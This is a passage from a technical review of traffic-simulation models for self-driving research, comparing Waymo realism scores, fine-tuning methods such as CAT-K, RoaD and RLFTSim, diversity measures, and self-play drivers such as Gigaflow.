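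Fauth tested seven simulators on 200 scenes, with one rollout per scene and about five trajectories in each. These are five of them:

| Simulator | Realism score | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.371 | 0.162 | 0.108 |
| Constant velocity, half speed | 0.466 | 0.286 | 0.088 |
| Intelligent Driver Model on random routes | 0.669 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| SMART, stopped at 80% of training | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.706 |
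| SMART, fully trained | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.689 |

Halving the speed of the constant-velocity cars raised their realism score by 0.095. On separate measures, fidelity improved and coverage fell slightly, which fits Fauth's explanation that slower cars collide and leave the road less often but do not behave in more varied ways. The last fifth of SMART's training made its driving more realistic but may have reduced its coverage. The measured drop was only 0.017, and Fauth found that changing the number of scenes alone could shift the measures by about 0.1.

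These two measures use the same features as the benchmark, including the false infractions, so a simulated collision can count as realistic because it resembles a false one in the logs. They also pool trajectories from all scenes, so a right turn at one junction can make up for a missing right turn at another. Fauth tried comparing each simulated trajectory only with the log of its own scene, which avoids the pooling but again leaves only one recorded future for comparison. Coverage calculated this way ranked the seven simulators almost exactly as the realism score did, so it added little. The two measures are most useful for finding out why a score has changed and less suitable for ranking nearly equal simulators.

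### Current standing

Published scores under the 2025 rules include the following. Those for CAT-K and UniMM show the leaderboard on 30 April 2025.

| Simulator | Realism score |
|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 |
| CAT-K | 0.785 |
| UniMM | 0.783 |
| CNeVA | 0.7145 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.6988 |
| Constant velocity | 0.3985 |

*AutoWorld* (2026) reports the highest score among simulators trained only by imitation, slightly above that of RLFTSim, which Ahmadi and colleagues tuned to the realism score itself. Most of the leading entries are closed-loop models or models of the same type as SMART. CNeVA, the simulator in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents*, lets users adjust how agents behave but scores about 0.07 less than the leaders. It falls short mainly on collisions and road departures. The paper attributes this to errors that accumulate because the model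 plans all eight seconds in open loop.

The leading scores are now too close to establish which simulator is more realistic. AutoWorld is only 0.0015 ahead of the score that CAT-K had reached almost a year earlier, and 0.0008 ahead of RLFTSim. Small choices in the scoring can change a score by as much as these gaps. When Ahmadi and colleagues recalculated older results with the 2025 weights, they assumed a perfect red-light score for models that Waymo had never tested on red lights. If such a model's true red-light likelihood were 0.98, this assumption would raise its overall score by 0.001. False road departures could lower a score by 0.009, about ten times the gap between AutoWorld and RLFTSim.

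## Experiments that fine-tune simulators on their own rollouts

SMART and the similar simulators that lead the Waymo benchmark first learn to imitate recorded driving. Many developers then fine-tune them, which means training the simulators further on rollouts they generated, so that they learn to cope with their own errors. Fine-tuning raises the realism score slightly, but measurements from 2026 show that it has also made the rollouts less varied.

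### Motion as a sequence of tokens

SMART moves road users much as a language model writes text, by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. A language model's tokens are words or parts of words, while SMART's are half-second pieces of motion that represent clusters of similar pieces in the recordings. One token may move a car 5 m straight ahead, and another 4 m along a slight left curve.

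Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, worked with a small version of SMART that has 7 million parameters and 2,048 motion tokens. It simulates eight seconds of traffic in 16 rounds:

1. For each agent, the network combines the agent's past tokens with nearby pieces of the map and the past tokens of nearby agents.
2. It assigns a probability to each of the 2,048 tokens.
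3. The simulator draws one token for each agent and carries out the motion.

Within a round, the agents choose independently, so the probability of their joint move is a product:

$$\pi(c_t\mid h_t,M)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi(c^i_t\mid h_t,M),$$

where $c^i_t$ is the token of agent $i$, $h_t$ the history of all agents and $M$ the map.

Training raises the probability that the network gives to the token matching what the recorded driver did, which makes several modes easy to represent. At the fork in the earlier example, the network can give 70% of the probability to tokens that continue straight, 30% to tokens that begin the turn, and almost none to tokens that lead onto the verge between them.

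Hwang and colleagues point out that the fixed vocabulary also limits fine variation, because the simulator has to approximate any motion outside it by the nearest token. Ahmadi and colleagues add that half-second tokens may make agents slow to respond. A car at 10 m/s covers 5 m before the simulator can choose its next token.

### CAT-K: following the token closest to the log

During the first stage of training, SMART sees only recorded histories, so its errors compound in simulation. Token models can also get stuck repeating the same token. Wang and colleagues found this in under 0.5% of cases with a similar simulator they built for *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, and the repetition could lead to a collision with an obstacle or the road edge.

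One remedy is to let the model drive during training and teach it to predict, at every step, the token that leads back to the recorded trajectory. This fails when the model takes a different route from the recorded driver. If the driver turned left and the model goes straight, the model would learn to swerve towards a trajectory on another road.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a method called Closest Among Top-K, or CAT-K. At each step, every agent considers only its $K$ most probable tokens and carries out the one that brings it closest to its logged position. The training target is the best correction among all tokens in the vocabulary $V$:

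$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top-}K} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big),\qquad \hat c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,V} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $f(s_t,c)$ is the state that token $c$ leads to, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the logged state, and $d$ is the average distance between the corners of the two rectangles. With $K=1$, the agent always follows the model's most probable token. With $K=2{,}048$, it follows the log as closely as the vocabulary allows, which amounts to ordinary imitation. Values in between produce states that the model might reach and for which the log still provides sensible training targets.

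Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the tokens during fine-tuning on 880 validation scenes, with 32 rollouts per scene.

| Fine-tuning | Realism score | minADE₃₂ (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 | 1.315 |
| More imitation from logged states | 0.7590 | 1.304 |
| Imitation from logged states with noise | 0.7562 | 1.346 |
| Random choice among the 5 likeliest tokens | 0.6478 | 1.880 |
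| Always the likeliest token | 0.6361 | 1.870 |
| Closest among 5 | 0.7423 | 1.468 |
| Closest among 32 | 0.7616 | 1.311 |
| Closest among 64 | 0.7602 | 1.303 |

Fine-tuning with random choices made the model much worse than leaving it as it was, as expected if the log stops being a valid target once the simulated route diverges from the logged one. CAT-K helped only when $K$ was large enough for the likely tokens to include one close to the log. It did not clearly improve minADE, since more imitation from logged states lowered minADE slightly more than CAT-K with $K=32$ did.

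On the official 2024 test, CAT-K raised the small SMART model's score from 0.7591 to 0.7702, higher than the 0.7614 of a version with 102 million parameters. But when Zhang and colleagues tuned the small model thoroughly without closed-loop training, it reached 0.7671, so only 0.0031 of the 0.0111 improvement required closed-loop training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CAT-K on a planner. Fine-tuning with CAT-K cut the planner's collision rate from 5.7% to 4.2% and its off-road rate from 0.53% to 0.35%. Fine-tuning on the planner's most likely choices gave a lower mean ADE than CAT-K (1.18 m compared with 1.31 m) but raised the off-road rate to 1.38%. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on the most likely choices pulls all the planner's options towards the one logged path and averages them.

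### RoaD: reusing rollouts as recordings

CAT-K teaches the model to correct every small deviation from the log, although a driver who is 30 cm further left than the recorded one may have no reason to steer back. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) dropped these corrections. Its method samples several candidate actions at each step, carries out the one closest to the log, and then uses the finished rollout as a new training recording. TITRATED did something similar with rollouts that had no infractions.

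The selection is essential. If a model $q$ imitated its own unselected rollouts, the expected adjustment would be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\nabla\log q(x)\big]=\int\nabla q(x)\,dx=\nabla 1=0 .$$

On average, therefore, the model learns only from favouring rollouts near the log. This is consistent with an experiment on a camera-based planner, in which RoaD lowered the rate of at-fault collisions and close encounters from 5.3% to 2.4% of simulations. When RoaD was used without the guidance towards the log, the rate was 5.8%.

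In traffic simulation, RoaD scored 0.7847 on the official test, compared with 0.7846 for CAT-K. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues list the original SMART at 0.7591 in the same table, but that score comes from the 2024 rules. Hwang and colleagues give 0.7814 for SMART under the 2025 rules, so RoaD's real gain over SMART is about 0.003. RoaD's practical advantage is that it can reuse old rollouts. On 880 validation scenes, fine-tuning on a single batch of rollouts raised the base model's score from 0.7653 to 0.7664, and fine-tuning on constantly refreshed rollouts raised it to 0.7673.

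Keeping rollouts close to the log can also limit how much a model improves. *OPTED* (2026) criticises a variant of RoaD for camera-based planners because its rollouts are biased towards the log and its training targets are often unsafe. OPTED uses unconstrained rollouts and targets from a teacher, and it improved planners more than the RoaD variant did for the same amount of training.

In *Apollo World*, the model follows its most probable token for several steps during fine-tuning, and a loss compares the resulting path with the log. Picking a single token is not differentiable, so the method computes gradients from the probability-weighted average of the 32 most probable tokens. The loss favours a single path, as mean error does, because it compares one path with one log. *Apollo World* also keeps its original imitation loss, which should limit this effect.

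### DecompGAIL: rewards from a discriminator

CAT-K and RoaD need the rollouts to stay near the log. Adversarial imitation doesn't have this requirement, because it rewards the simulator for driving that a discriminator, like the one in Symphony, classifies as human.

The method is known to be unstable with many agents. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to rewards that depend on other drivers' mistakes. If a simulated car drives perfectly while two cars nearby collide, it still gets a low reward, because recordings rarely contain such a scene and the discriminator classifies it as unrealistic. The problem grows quickly in dense traffic. A car with 20 neighbours takes part in 20 pairs, but its neighbours form another 190 pairs among themselves.

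Guo and colleagues therefore split the discriminator into two parts. The first part sees one car and the map and gives a score $S_i$ for how realistic the car's driving looks. The second sees the car with one neighbour $j$ at a time and gives a score $I_{ij}$. The reward is

$$r_i=-\log(1-S_i)-\sum_j w_{ij}\log(1-I_{ij}),$$

where the weight $w_{ij}$ falls with distance. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, so that it does not improve its own score by making others drive badly. The training starts from an imitation-trained SMART and keeps an imitation loss throughout.

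With this split, a crash between two neighbours no longer affects the careful driver's reward, and training was more stable than with an ordinary discriminator. But the second part does not receive the map as input, so it cannot determine which of two cars at a junction has the right of way.

### Rewards for fewer infractions

Reinforcement learning can use any reward that a program can compute from a rollout. Peng, Luo and colleagues used it to fine-tune a simulator in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024). Zhang and colleagues describe this work as a follow-up to BC-SAC that controls all the traffic in a scene instead of one car. Ahmadi and colleagues say that it used displacement error as a reward. They object that this gives poor guidance once a simulated car has left the logged path, because a car in danger should deal with the danger and not jerk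 back towards the recording.

Wang and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning methods on their simulator, using feedback about infractions. REINFORCE makes rollouts with high rewards more likely. A2C adds a network that predicts the reward to reduce noise. GRPO compares each rollout with others from the same scene and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

| Method | Realism score | Mean ADE (m) | minADE (m) | Collisions | Off-road |
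|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.724 | 2.82 | 1.32 | 12.4% | 15.3% |
| REINFORCE | 0.694 | 2.85 | 2.12 | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| A2C | 0.703 | 2.77 | 2.01 | 7.5% | 10.7% |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 2.59 | 1.46 | 9.3% | 12.0% |

REINFORCE and A2C left the mean error almost unchanged but raised the minimum error by more than half. The typical rollout was about as far from the log as before, but the closest one was much further away, as happens when rollouts resemble one another. Wang and colleagues also plotted the end points of 256 rollouts for one vehicle and found them bunched together after REINFORCE and A2C. They conclude that unconstrained reinforcement learning strengthens the original model's cautious modes and suppresses the others. GRPO prevented most of this loss of diversity while still removing a quarter of the collisions, although its minimum error also rose.

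### RLFTSim: the realism score as a reward

If a penalty for infractions makes driving less realistic, one can reward realism directly. The Waymo realism score (RMM) is awkward as a reward because it gives one number for a whole set of rollouts and does not show which of them were good. RLFTSim, the method of Ahmadi and colleagues, solves this by leaving out one rollout at a time. The reward for rollout $i$ is

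$$r_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{RMM}_{-j}-\mathrm{RMM}_{-i},$$

where $\mathrm{RMM}_{-i}$ is the score of the set without rollout $i$. Suppose the score is 0.780 without the first, second or third of four rollouts, and 0.788 without the fourth. The average is 0.782, so the first three each get a reward of 0.002 and the fourth gets −0.006. The set is better without the fourth rollout, and training makes such rollouts less likely.

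A simpler alternative scores each rollout on its own and subtracts the average score of the others. Ahmadi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of this reward stays roughly constant as $N$ grows, while the variance of the leave-one-out reward falls as $1/N^2$. They confirmed the difference in a test with SMART. They fine-tuned with four rollouts per scene and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

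They then compared five rewards on all 44,097 validation scenes. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Reward | Realism score | minADE₃₂ (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original SMART) | 0.7804 (0.0003) | 1.302 (0.004) |
| Realism, leave-one-out | 0.7830 (0.0003) | 1.315 (0.004) |
| Realism, each rollout separately | 0.7821 (0.0003) | 1.323 (0.004) |
| Fewer infractions and low ADE | 0.7803 (0.0003) | 1.331 (0.005) |
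| Low minADE | 0.7801 (0.0003) | 1.320 (0.005) |
| Fewer infractions | 0.7786 (0.0004) | 1.346 (0.004) |

A test that compared the models scene by scene confirmed that rewarding only fewer infractions lowered realism.

Even rewarding a low minADE did not improve minADE, probably because this reward also scored each rollout separately. The minADE of a single rollout is its ADE, so the reward favours one central path, and the best of 32 similar paths is often further from the log than the best of 32 varied ones.

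Ahmadi and colleagues counted infractions on a fifth of the validation scenes.

| Reward | Realism score | Collisions | Off-road | Mean ADE (m) | minADE₃₂ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 2.59 | 1.30 |
| Realism, leave-one-out | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 2.55 | 1.31 |
| Fewer infractions and low ADE | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% | 2.39 | 1.32 |
| Fewer infractions | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 2.62 | 1.36 |

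The realism reward removed as many collisions as the direct penalty did, without the same loss of accuracy. The collision and off-road rates were already close to the 4.2% and 16.3% that Cornelisse counted in the recordings. A penalty that pushes the off-road rate further below 16.3% may mostly remove harmless driving that faulty maps show as off-road.

The infraction reward lowered the realism score by 0.0018 in the table covering all validation scenes, but the score did not change in the table covering the smaller set. The larger test is more reliable. Its standard errors account for variation between scenes but not between repeated fine-tuning runs.

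Tests on fewer scenes have larger standard errors. If realism scores vary between scenes as much as they did for Ahmadi and colleagues, the standard error is about 0.0016 for 4% of the validation scenes and 0.0023 for the 2% (880 scenes) that Zhang and colleagues and Garcia-Cobo and colleagues used. Comparing two models on the same scenes is more precise than these figures suggest, because a difficult scene lowers both scores. Still, 880 scenes are hardly enough to establish RoaD's gain of 0.0011 from a single batch of rollouts.

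The gains from realism rewards also level off quickly. On the smaller set, RLFTSim closed about 9% of the gap between SMART's score and the 0.8293 that an exact copy of the log receives. Its score peaked after half a pass through the training data and then declined slightly. A weaker SMART, trained for only one pass, improved much more, from 0.7507 to 0.7642. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the levelling off may partly reflect flaws in the score.

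Garcia-Cobo and colleagues report that SMART-R1, the system from the R1-style fine-tuning work mentioned earlier, combines a realism reward with CAT-K. It scored 0.7858 on the official test, practically the same as RLFTSim's 0.7857, but had a lower minADE (1.289 m versus 1.325 m). High scores for these two systems are weaker evidence of realism than the same scores for other methods, because both were trained to improve the score itself.

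### Measuring the loss of diversity

None of these experiments measured diversity directly. Hwang and colleagues did so in *Flow-ERD* with Cross-Pair Diversity (CPD), which does not use the log. The distance between rollouts $\tau$ and $\tau'$ is

$$d(\tau,\tau')=\sqrt{\sum_{c}\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}\cdot\frac{1}{N_cT}\sum_{i\in c}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p^i_t-p'^i_t\rVert^2}\,,$$

where $c$ runs over vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, $N_c$ is the number of agents of that type, and $p^i_t$ and $p'^i_t$ are an agent's positions in the two rollouts. The constant $\sigma_c$ is a typical scale for each type, so that fast cars do not drown out pedestrians. CPD is the average over all pairs of the $K$ rollouts of a scene, and then over all scenes:

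$$\mathrm{CPD}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{\omega\in W}\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}d\big(\tau^{(k)}_\omega,\tau^{(l)}_\omega\big).$$

If a share $q$ of the rollouts turns right at a fork, the two rollouts take different branches in about $2q(1-q)$ of the pairs. This is 42% for $q=30\%$ but only 2% for $q=1\%$, so CPD reflects common choices well and rare manoeuvres hardly at all. If $q$ starts at 30%, a 10% fall in CPD would mean that the share of right turns had dropped to about 25%.

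CPD also doesn't distinguish a choice from an error. In a scene with ten cars, if one takes a different road and its root-mean-square displacement is 8 m, the distance before scaling is $8/\sqrt{10}\approx2.5$ m. The result is the same if all ten cars drift 2.5 m from their lanes.

Hwang and colleagues applied the measure to SMART and four fine-tuned versions of it on 4% of the validation scenes. The table also gives results from the official test, which does not include CPD.

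| Simulator | Realism, validation | minADE, validation (m) | CPD, validation | Realism, test | minADE, test (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7807 | 1.323 | 0.1655 | 0.7814 | 1.393 |
| RoaD | 0.7847 | 1.260 | 0.1585 | 0.7847 | 1.304 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7848 | 1.299 | 0.1510 | 0.7857 | 1.325 |
| CAT-K | 0.7842 | 1.300 | 0.1491 | 0.7846 | 1.307 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7854 | 1.287 | 0.1420 | 0.7864 | 1.421 |

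On the validation scenes, all four methods raised the realism score and lowered minADE, but diversity fell by 4% to 14%. A developer who checked only realism and minADE would have missed this loss.

Fine-tuning reduces diversity more consistently than it improves minADE. On the official test, DecompGAIL's minADE was higher than SMART's. Ahmadi and colleagues also found that RLFTSim raised minADE, from 1.302 to 1.315 m. Hwang and colleagues measured a fall for RLFTSim, but their result is weaker evidence because they used only 4% of the validation scenes, while Ahmadi and colleagues used all of them. The standard error on 4% of the scenes would be about 0.02 m, almost as large as the fall. The ranking of the four methods by realism on the validation scenes is equally uncertain, since their scores differ by at most 0.0012.

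A model can lose rare manoeuvres and still improve its minADE. Suppose 1% of drivers make a U-turn, and the model makes one in 1% of its rollouts. A set of 32 rollouts then contains at least one U-turn 28% of the time. If missing a U-turn adds 10 m of displacement error, a model that never makes one has an average minADE only $0.01\times0.28\times10\approx0.03$ m higher. Slightly more accurate speeds on ordinary routes can offset that increase. The realism score barely rewards even a common turn, so it does little to prevent the loss of rare ones.

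Some of the lost diversity was probably error. If RoaD works as intended, it favours right turns where drivers turned right and straight paths where they went straight, so it should reduce drift more than it reduces the variety of manoeuvres. RoaD also lost the least diversity. CAT-K's corrections may remove some natural variation along with the error, because they teach agents to return to one exact path.

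Removing infractions probably doesn't explain the whole loss. In the tests by Ahmadi and colleagues, RLFTSim removed infractions for at most about 1.6% of agents, so those agents would need to have strayed much further than others to account for a 9% fall in CPD. Hwang and colleagues did not publish CPD with infractions excluded for these four methods, so it is unknown how much of the lost behaviour was legitimate driving.

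It is also unclear whether wider sampling could restore the diversity. Token simulators usually sample from only the most likely tokens, and including more tokens makes the rollouts more varied. Hwang and colleagues varied the number of tokens for the original SMART but not for its fine-tuned versions. Without that test on the fine-tuned versions, we can't tell whether fine-tuning worsened the trade-off between realism and diversity or moved the model to a different point on the same trade-off.

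### Flow-ERD: spread from sliding cars and from real choices

Hwang and colleagues also built a simulator meant to keep its diversity. Its network uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion, instead of a vocabulary of tokens. It gradually turns random numbers into a two-second sequence of actions, and the simulator carries out the first half second before planning again. Each action consists of a forward movement, a sideways movement and a change of heading. The simulator uses all three for pedestrians but ignores the sideways movement for cars and bicycles, which cannot slide.

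To test this rule, Hwang and colleagues trained one version in which everyone could move sideways and one in which nobody could.

| Version | Realism score | minADE (m) | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pedestrians move sideways | 0.7836 | 1.302 | 0.1858 |
| Everyone moves sideways | 0.7823 | 1.299 | 0.2046 |
| Nobody moves sideways | 0.7824 | 1.296 | 0.1843 |
| First version, fine-tuned with RoaD | 0.7856 | 1.293 | 0.1639 |
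| First version, fine-tuned with ERD, β = 1 | 0.7876 | 1.262 | 0.1684 |
| First version, fine-tuned with ERD, β = 0.99 | 0.7869 | 1.272 | 0.1828 |

The version with sliding cars had the highest diversity of any simulator in the study, 10% above the version with the rule, but much of the extra diversity came from motion that real cars cannot perform. The fault did not show up in minADE, which was marginally lower (better) for the version with sliding cars.

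The fine-tuning method, entropy-regularised distillation (ERD), aims to reduce closed-loop errors without losing modes. To the reverse KL divergence it adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$J=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\gamma\,H(q)=(1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\beta\big)+\text{const},\qquad p_\beta\propto p^{\beta},\quad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

The second form follows from writing the entropy as $H(q)=-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$ and collecting terms. Adding the entropy reward is therefore the same as imitating a flattened distribution of human driving. With $\beta=1$ there is no flattening, and lower values of $\beta$ make rare behaviour more common.

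The density $p$ of human driving is unknown, so training uses a frozen copy of the original network to estimate which motions are plausible. A second network tracks what the current model produces. Training moves the model away from motions it produces too often and towards those to which the frozen copy assigns high probability. In the RTR experiments, imitating a frozen model worked badly because that model had faults. Here the frozen copy is used only for the first two seconds after a logged situation, where its predictions should be most reliable.

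With $\beta=1$, Flow-ERD scored 0.7878 on the official test, 0.0013 more than AutoWorld. Flow-ERD was more diverse than the fine-tuned versions of SMART, mainly because it was more diverse before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced its diversity by 9%, about as much as CAT-K reduced SMART's. With $\beta=0.99$, diversity fell by less than 2%, and the realism score was only 0.0007 lower than with $\beta=1$, a difference too small to matter on so few scenes.

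The 9% rise in CPD is much larger than the formula predicts. At the fork, flattening with $\beta=0.99$ raises the share of right turns only from 30% to 30.2%, and it widens a normal distribution by 0.5%. The likely reason for the gap is that the method applies $\beta$ at every noise level, although the underlying identity is exact only for motion without noise, as Hwang and colleagues note. In practice, $\beta$ is therefore a setting to tune by experiment.

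To check that the extra spread was legitimate, Hwang and colleagues also computed V-CPD, a version of CPD that sets a vehicle's contribution to zero if it collides or crosses the road edge during a rollout. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.98 raised CPD by 0.0202 and V-CPD by 0.0189, so about 94% of the gain remained after the correction. For every tested $\beta$ below 1, V-CPD was between 0.167 and 0.180, above SMART's uncorrected CPD of 0.1655. The correction does not cover pedestrians and cyclists, who may legitimately leave the road, or vehicles that drift within their lane.

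Part of the gain came from more varied manoeuvres. Hwang and colleagues sorted 64 simulated paths of the ego vehicle in each of 1,048 scenes into types, such as going straight and turning, and found that the mix of types became more even as $\beta$ fell. In one scene, SMART went straight in almost every rollout, while Flow-ERD with $\beta=0.99$ also produced some U-turns.

A more even mix of manoeuvres is not necessarily closer to how people drive. The right values for CPD and for the mix are unknown because each logged scene has only one recorded future. All of these comparisons also use the Waymo dataset, so fine-tuning may reduce diversity by a different amount on other roads.

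## Drivers trained by self-play, with and without human data

Unlike fine-tuning, self-play does not need to start from a model of human driving. Copies of one neural network drive all the cars in a scene, and the network learns by trial and error to get each car to its destination without infractions. Training directly reduces collisions, but the reward does not require the cars to drive like people.

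### Learning to drive without examples

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained drivers in this way on scenes from the Waymo dataset:

1. The simulator places up to 64 cars at their logged starting positions. Each car's goal is the point where its log ends.
2. Each car observes the road and the other vehicles within 50 m, with no memory of earlier steps.
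3. The shared network chooses one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering for each car, ten times a second.
4. A car earns 1 point for coming within 2 m of its goal and loses 0.75 points for a collision or for leaving the road. Cars that reach their goals disappear.
5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

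At first the cars drive at random and crash constantly. As the network improves, each car meets more competent traffic.

The network has about 50,000 parameters and trained for a day on one graphics processor. In 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.81% of agents reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These figures include cars that start beside their goals and only have to stay put. Without them, the collision rate is 0.5% and the off-road rate is 0.6%. The combined rate is therefore 1.1%, higher than the "less than 0.8%" in the paper's summary. The collision rate is equivalent to about one collision per half hour of driving. At 30 mph, human drivers have one police-reported crash in about 8,200 hours.

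About 9% of the test scenes had at least one failure, often at roundabouts or in crowded intersections. The drivers also did poorly with goals unlike those in training. When the researchers placed goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, only 53.5% of cars reached them. Another 15 minutes of training on those scenes raised that share to 100%.

Cornelisse and colleagues wanted drivers that reliably reach a given goal rather than copy recorded paths, so they did not score similarity to the log. They argue that if one scene in ten contains an unplanned crash, developers must repeatedly work out whether they have found a real problem or a simulator fault. They acknowledge that it is unclear how closely their agents resemble real road users.

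The self-play drivers' reported infraction rates are at least 15 times lower than those of two leading imitation models, though the reported collision rates differ by a factor of 11 to 14. The comparison gives self-play an advantage because the imitation models were entries in the Waymo benchmark, where simulators are not given information about where the recorded drivers went.

### Why safe driving can still look strange

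Many ways of driving avoid collisions. Two cars that meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and they earn the same reward either way. A network trained only by self-play could therefore learn to drive on the opposite side from human drivers without ever crashing into copies of itself.

The reward also encourages haste, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, typically by 1% per step. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, drivers trained by pure self-play took 3.8 seconds on average to finish scenes that last nine seconds in the recordings. At a 1% discount and ten steps a second, reaching the goal after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 points, and reaching it after nine seconds is worth 0.40.

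### What ADE measures for a self-play driver

ADE measures accuracy for a prediction model because the model's task is to predict what the recorded driver did. A self-play driver does not have that task, so *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) interprets closed-loop ADE as a measure of behavioural similarity. It is an imperfect measure of similarity, because once the surrounding cars depart from their logged paths, the recorded driver's path no longer shows how a person would respond to the simulated situation.

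Taking a driver's goal from the log reveals part of what the driver is meant to predict. At the fork, a simulator that turns right exactly as often as people do has an expected mean final error of 8.4 m. A driver that receives the logged end point as its goal always takes the logged branch, so its error is 0, even though it has not learned how often people turn right. Its rollouts also no longer vary between the branches.

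The goal fixes where a car ends up but not when it gets there. Suppose a recorded driver covers 80 m in eight seconds at a steady speed, and a self-play driver covers the same distance in four seconds and then waits. The final error is 0, but the ADE is 20 m. Drivers trained by pure self-play in the "pinch of human data" study showed this pattern, with an average error of 13.3 m along the road and 2.4 m sideways.

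### Gigaflow: self-play at a much larger scale

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver trained at Apple over 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow. Up to 150 agents at a time drove to random destinations on distorted versions of eight synthetic maps. The training used no human driving data.

The claim that "naturalistic" driving emerges entirely from self-play needs some qualification, because the reward includes human conventions. Training uses no human recordings, but besides goals and infractions, the reward covers lane position, direction of travel, comfort, red lights and stop signs.

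In one test, 50 simulated cautious drivers shared a map, and each travelled 3 million km on average before any collision or road departure. That is more than seven times the distance between police-reported crashes in Teoh and colleagues' human data. Self-play drivers can thus crash less often per kilometre than people in real traffic, at least when every car runs the same cautious policy and the simulation omits the random disturbances used in training.

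The drivers did less well at driving like people. The following test used the Waymo validation scenes and placed one car under test among cars that followed logged paths at speeds set by the Intelligent Driver Model.

| Driver | Collisions | Off-road | ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 0.61% | 0.32% | 0 |
| Imitation | 4.59% | 1.11% | 2.26 |
| Gigaflow | 0.43% | 0.43% | 5.87 |

Gigaflow collided less than a tenth as often as the imitation model but strayed more than twice as far from the log. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 of its collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and Gigaflow's fault. The rest either resulted from the rule-based cars' behaviour or were already under way when the scene began, usually with a pedestrian.

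The main quantitative evidence that Gigaflow drives like a human is its realism score of 0.62 on the Waymo benchmark under the 2023 rules. Gigaflow was not trained on Waymo data, yet it scored above MTR+++ (0.61) and just below MVTE (0.64). But traffic that never moves scored 0.50 in the same comparison, and its collision likelihood was practically equal to Gigaflow's. Gigaflow's likelihood for speed, the feature that best reveals rushed or hesitant driving, was 0.26, compared with 0.44 for MVTE. Adding slight random noise to the simulated positions, to imitate sensor errors, raised the realism score by about 0.02 without changing how the cars drove.

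The weights introduced in 2025 reward low infraction rates even more. With the same component scores and an assumed perfect red-light score, motionless traffic would get about 0.64 under these weights. A self-play driver that scores 0.70 under them is therefore not far above this trivial baseline.

Gigaflow produces varied driving styles. Each agent receives its own randomly drawn reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others tend to run red lights. *SHRED* (2026), which trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians with separate rewards and motion models, attributes Gigaflow's diversity mainly to such settings. The designers choose the range of each setting, so the mix of styles may not match the mix on real roads.

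*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a smaller project modelled on Gigaflow, performed worse than Gigaflow. Its drivers exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. The last fault is a natural risk of self-play, because the other cars in training are copies of the same driver and have learned to cooperate.

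### How a human reference changes the reward

One way to make self-play more human is to penalise the driver for departing from a reference policy trained on human data. The penalty is usually a KL divergence with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\,D,\qquad D=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \text{ or }\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the driver's action probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the reference. For a single decision in which each action $a$ has a fixed value $Q(a)$, the best policies under the reverse and forward divergence are

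$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}\quad\text{(reverse)},\qquad \pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\mu-Q(a)}\quad\text{(forward)},$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 60% of human drivers wait before passing a parked van, and that waiting makes them arrive after eight seconds instead of six. With a discount of 1% per step, the delay reduces the discounted reward by 0.1 points. The table shows how often the trained driver still waits.

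| Weight $\lambda$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 5.8% |
| 0.08 | 30% | 33% |
| 1 | 58% | 58% |

When the weight on divergence from human driving is small, a minor gain in speed almost eliminates a common human habit, even though neither choice causes a collision. The forward divergence preserves more of the habit because it penalises missing modes more heavily. Real training rescales rewards, so the same weight can have a different effect in another system.

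### From 200 scenes to a pinch of data

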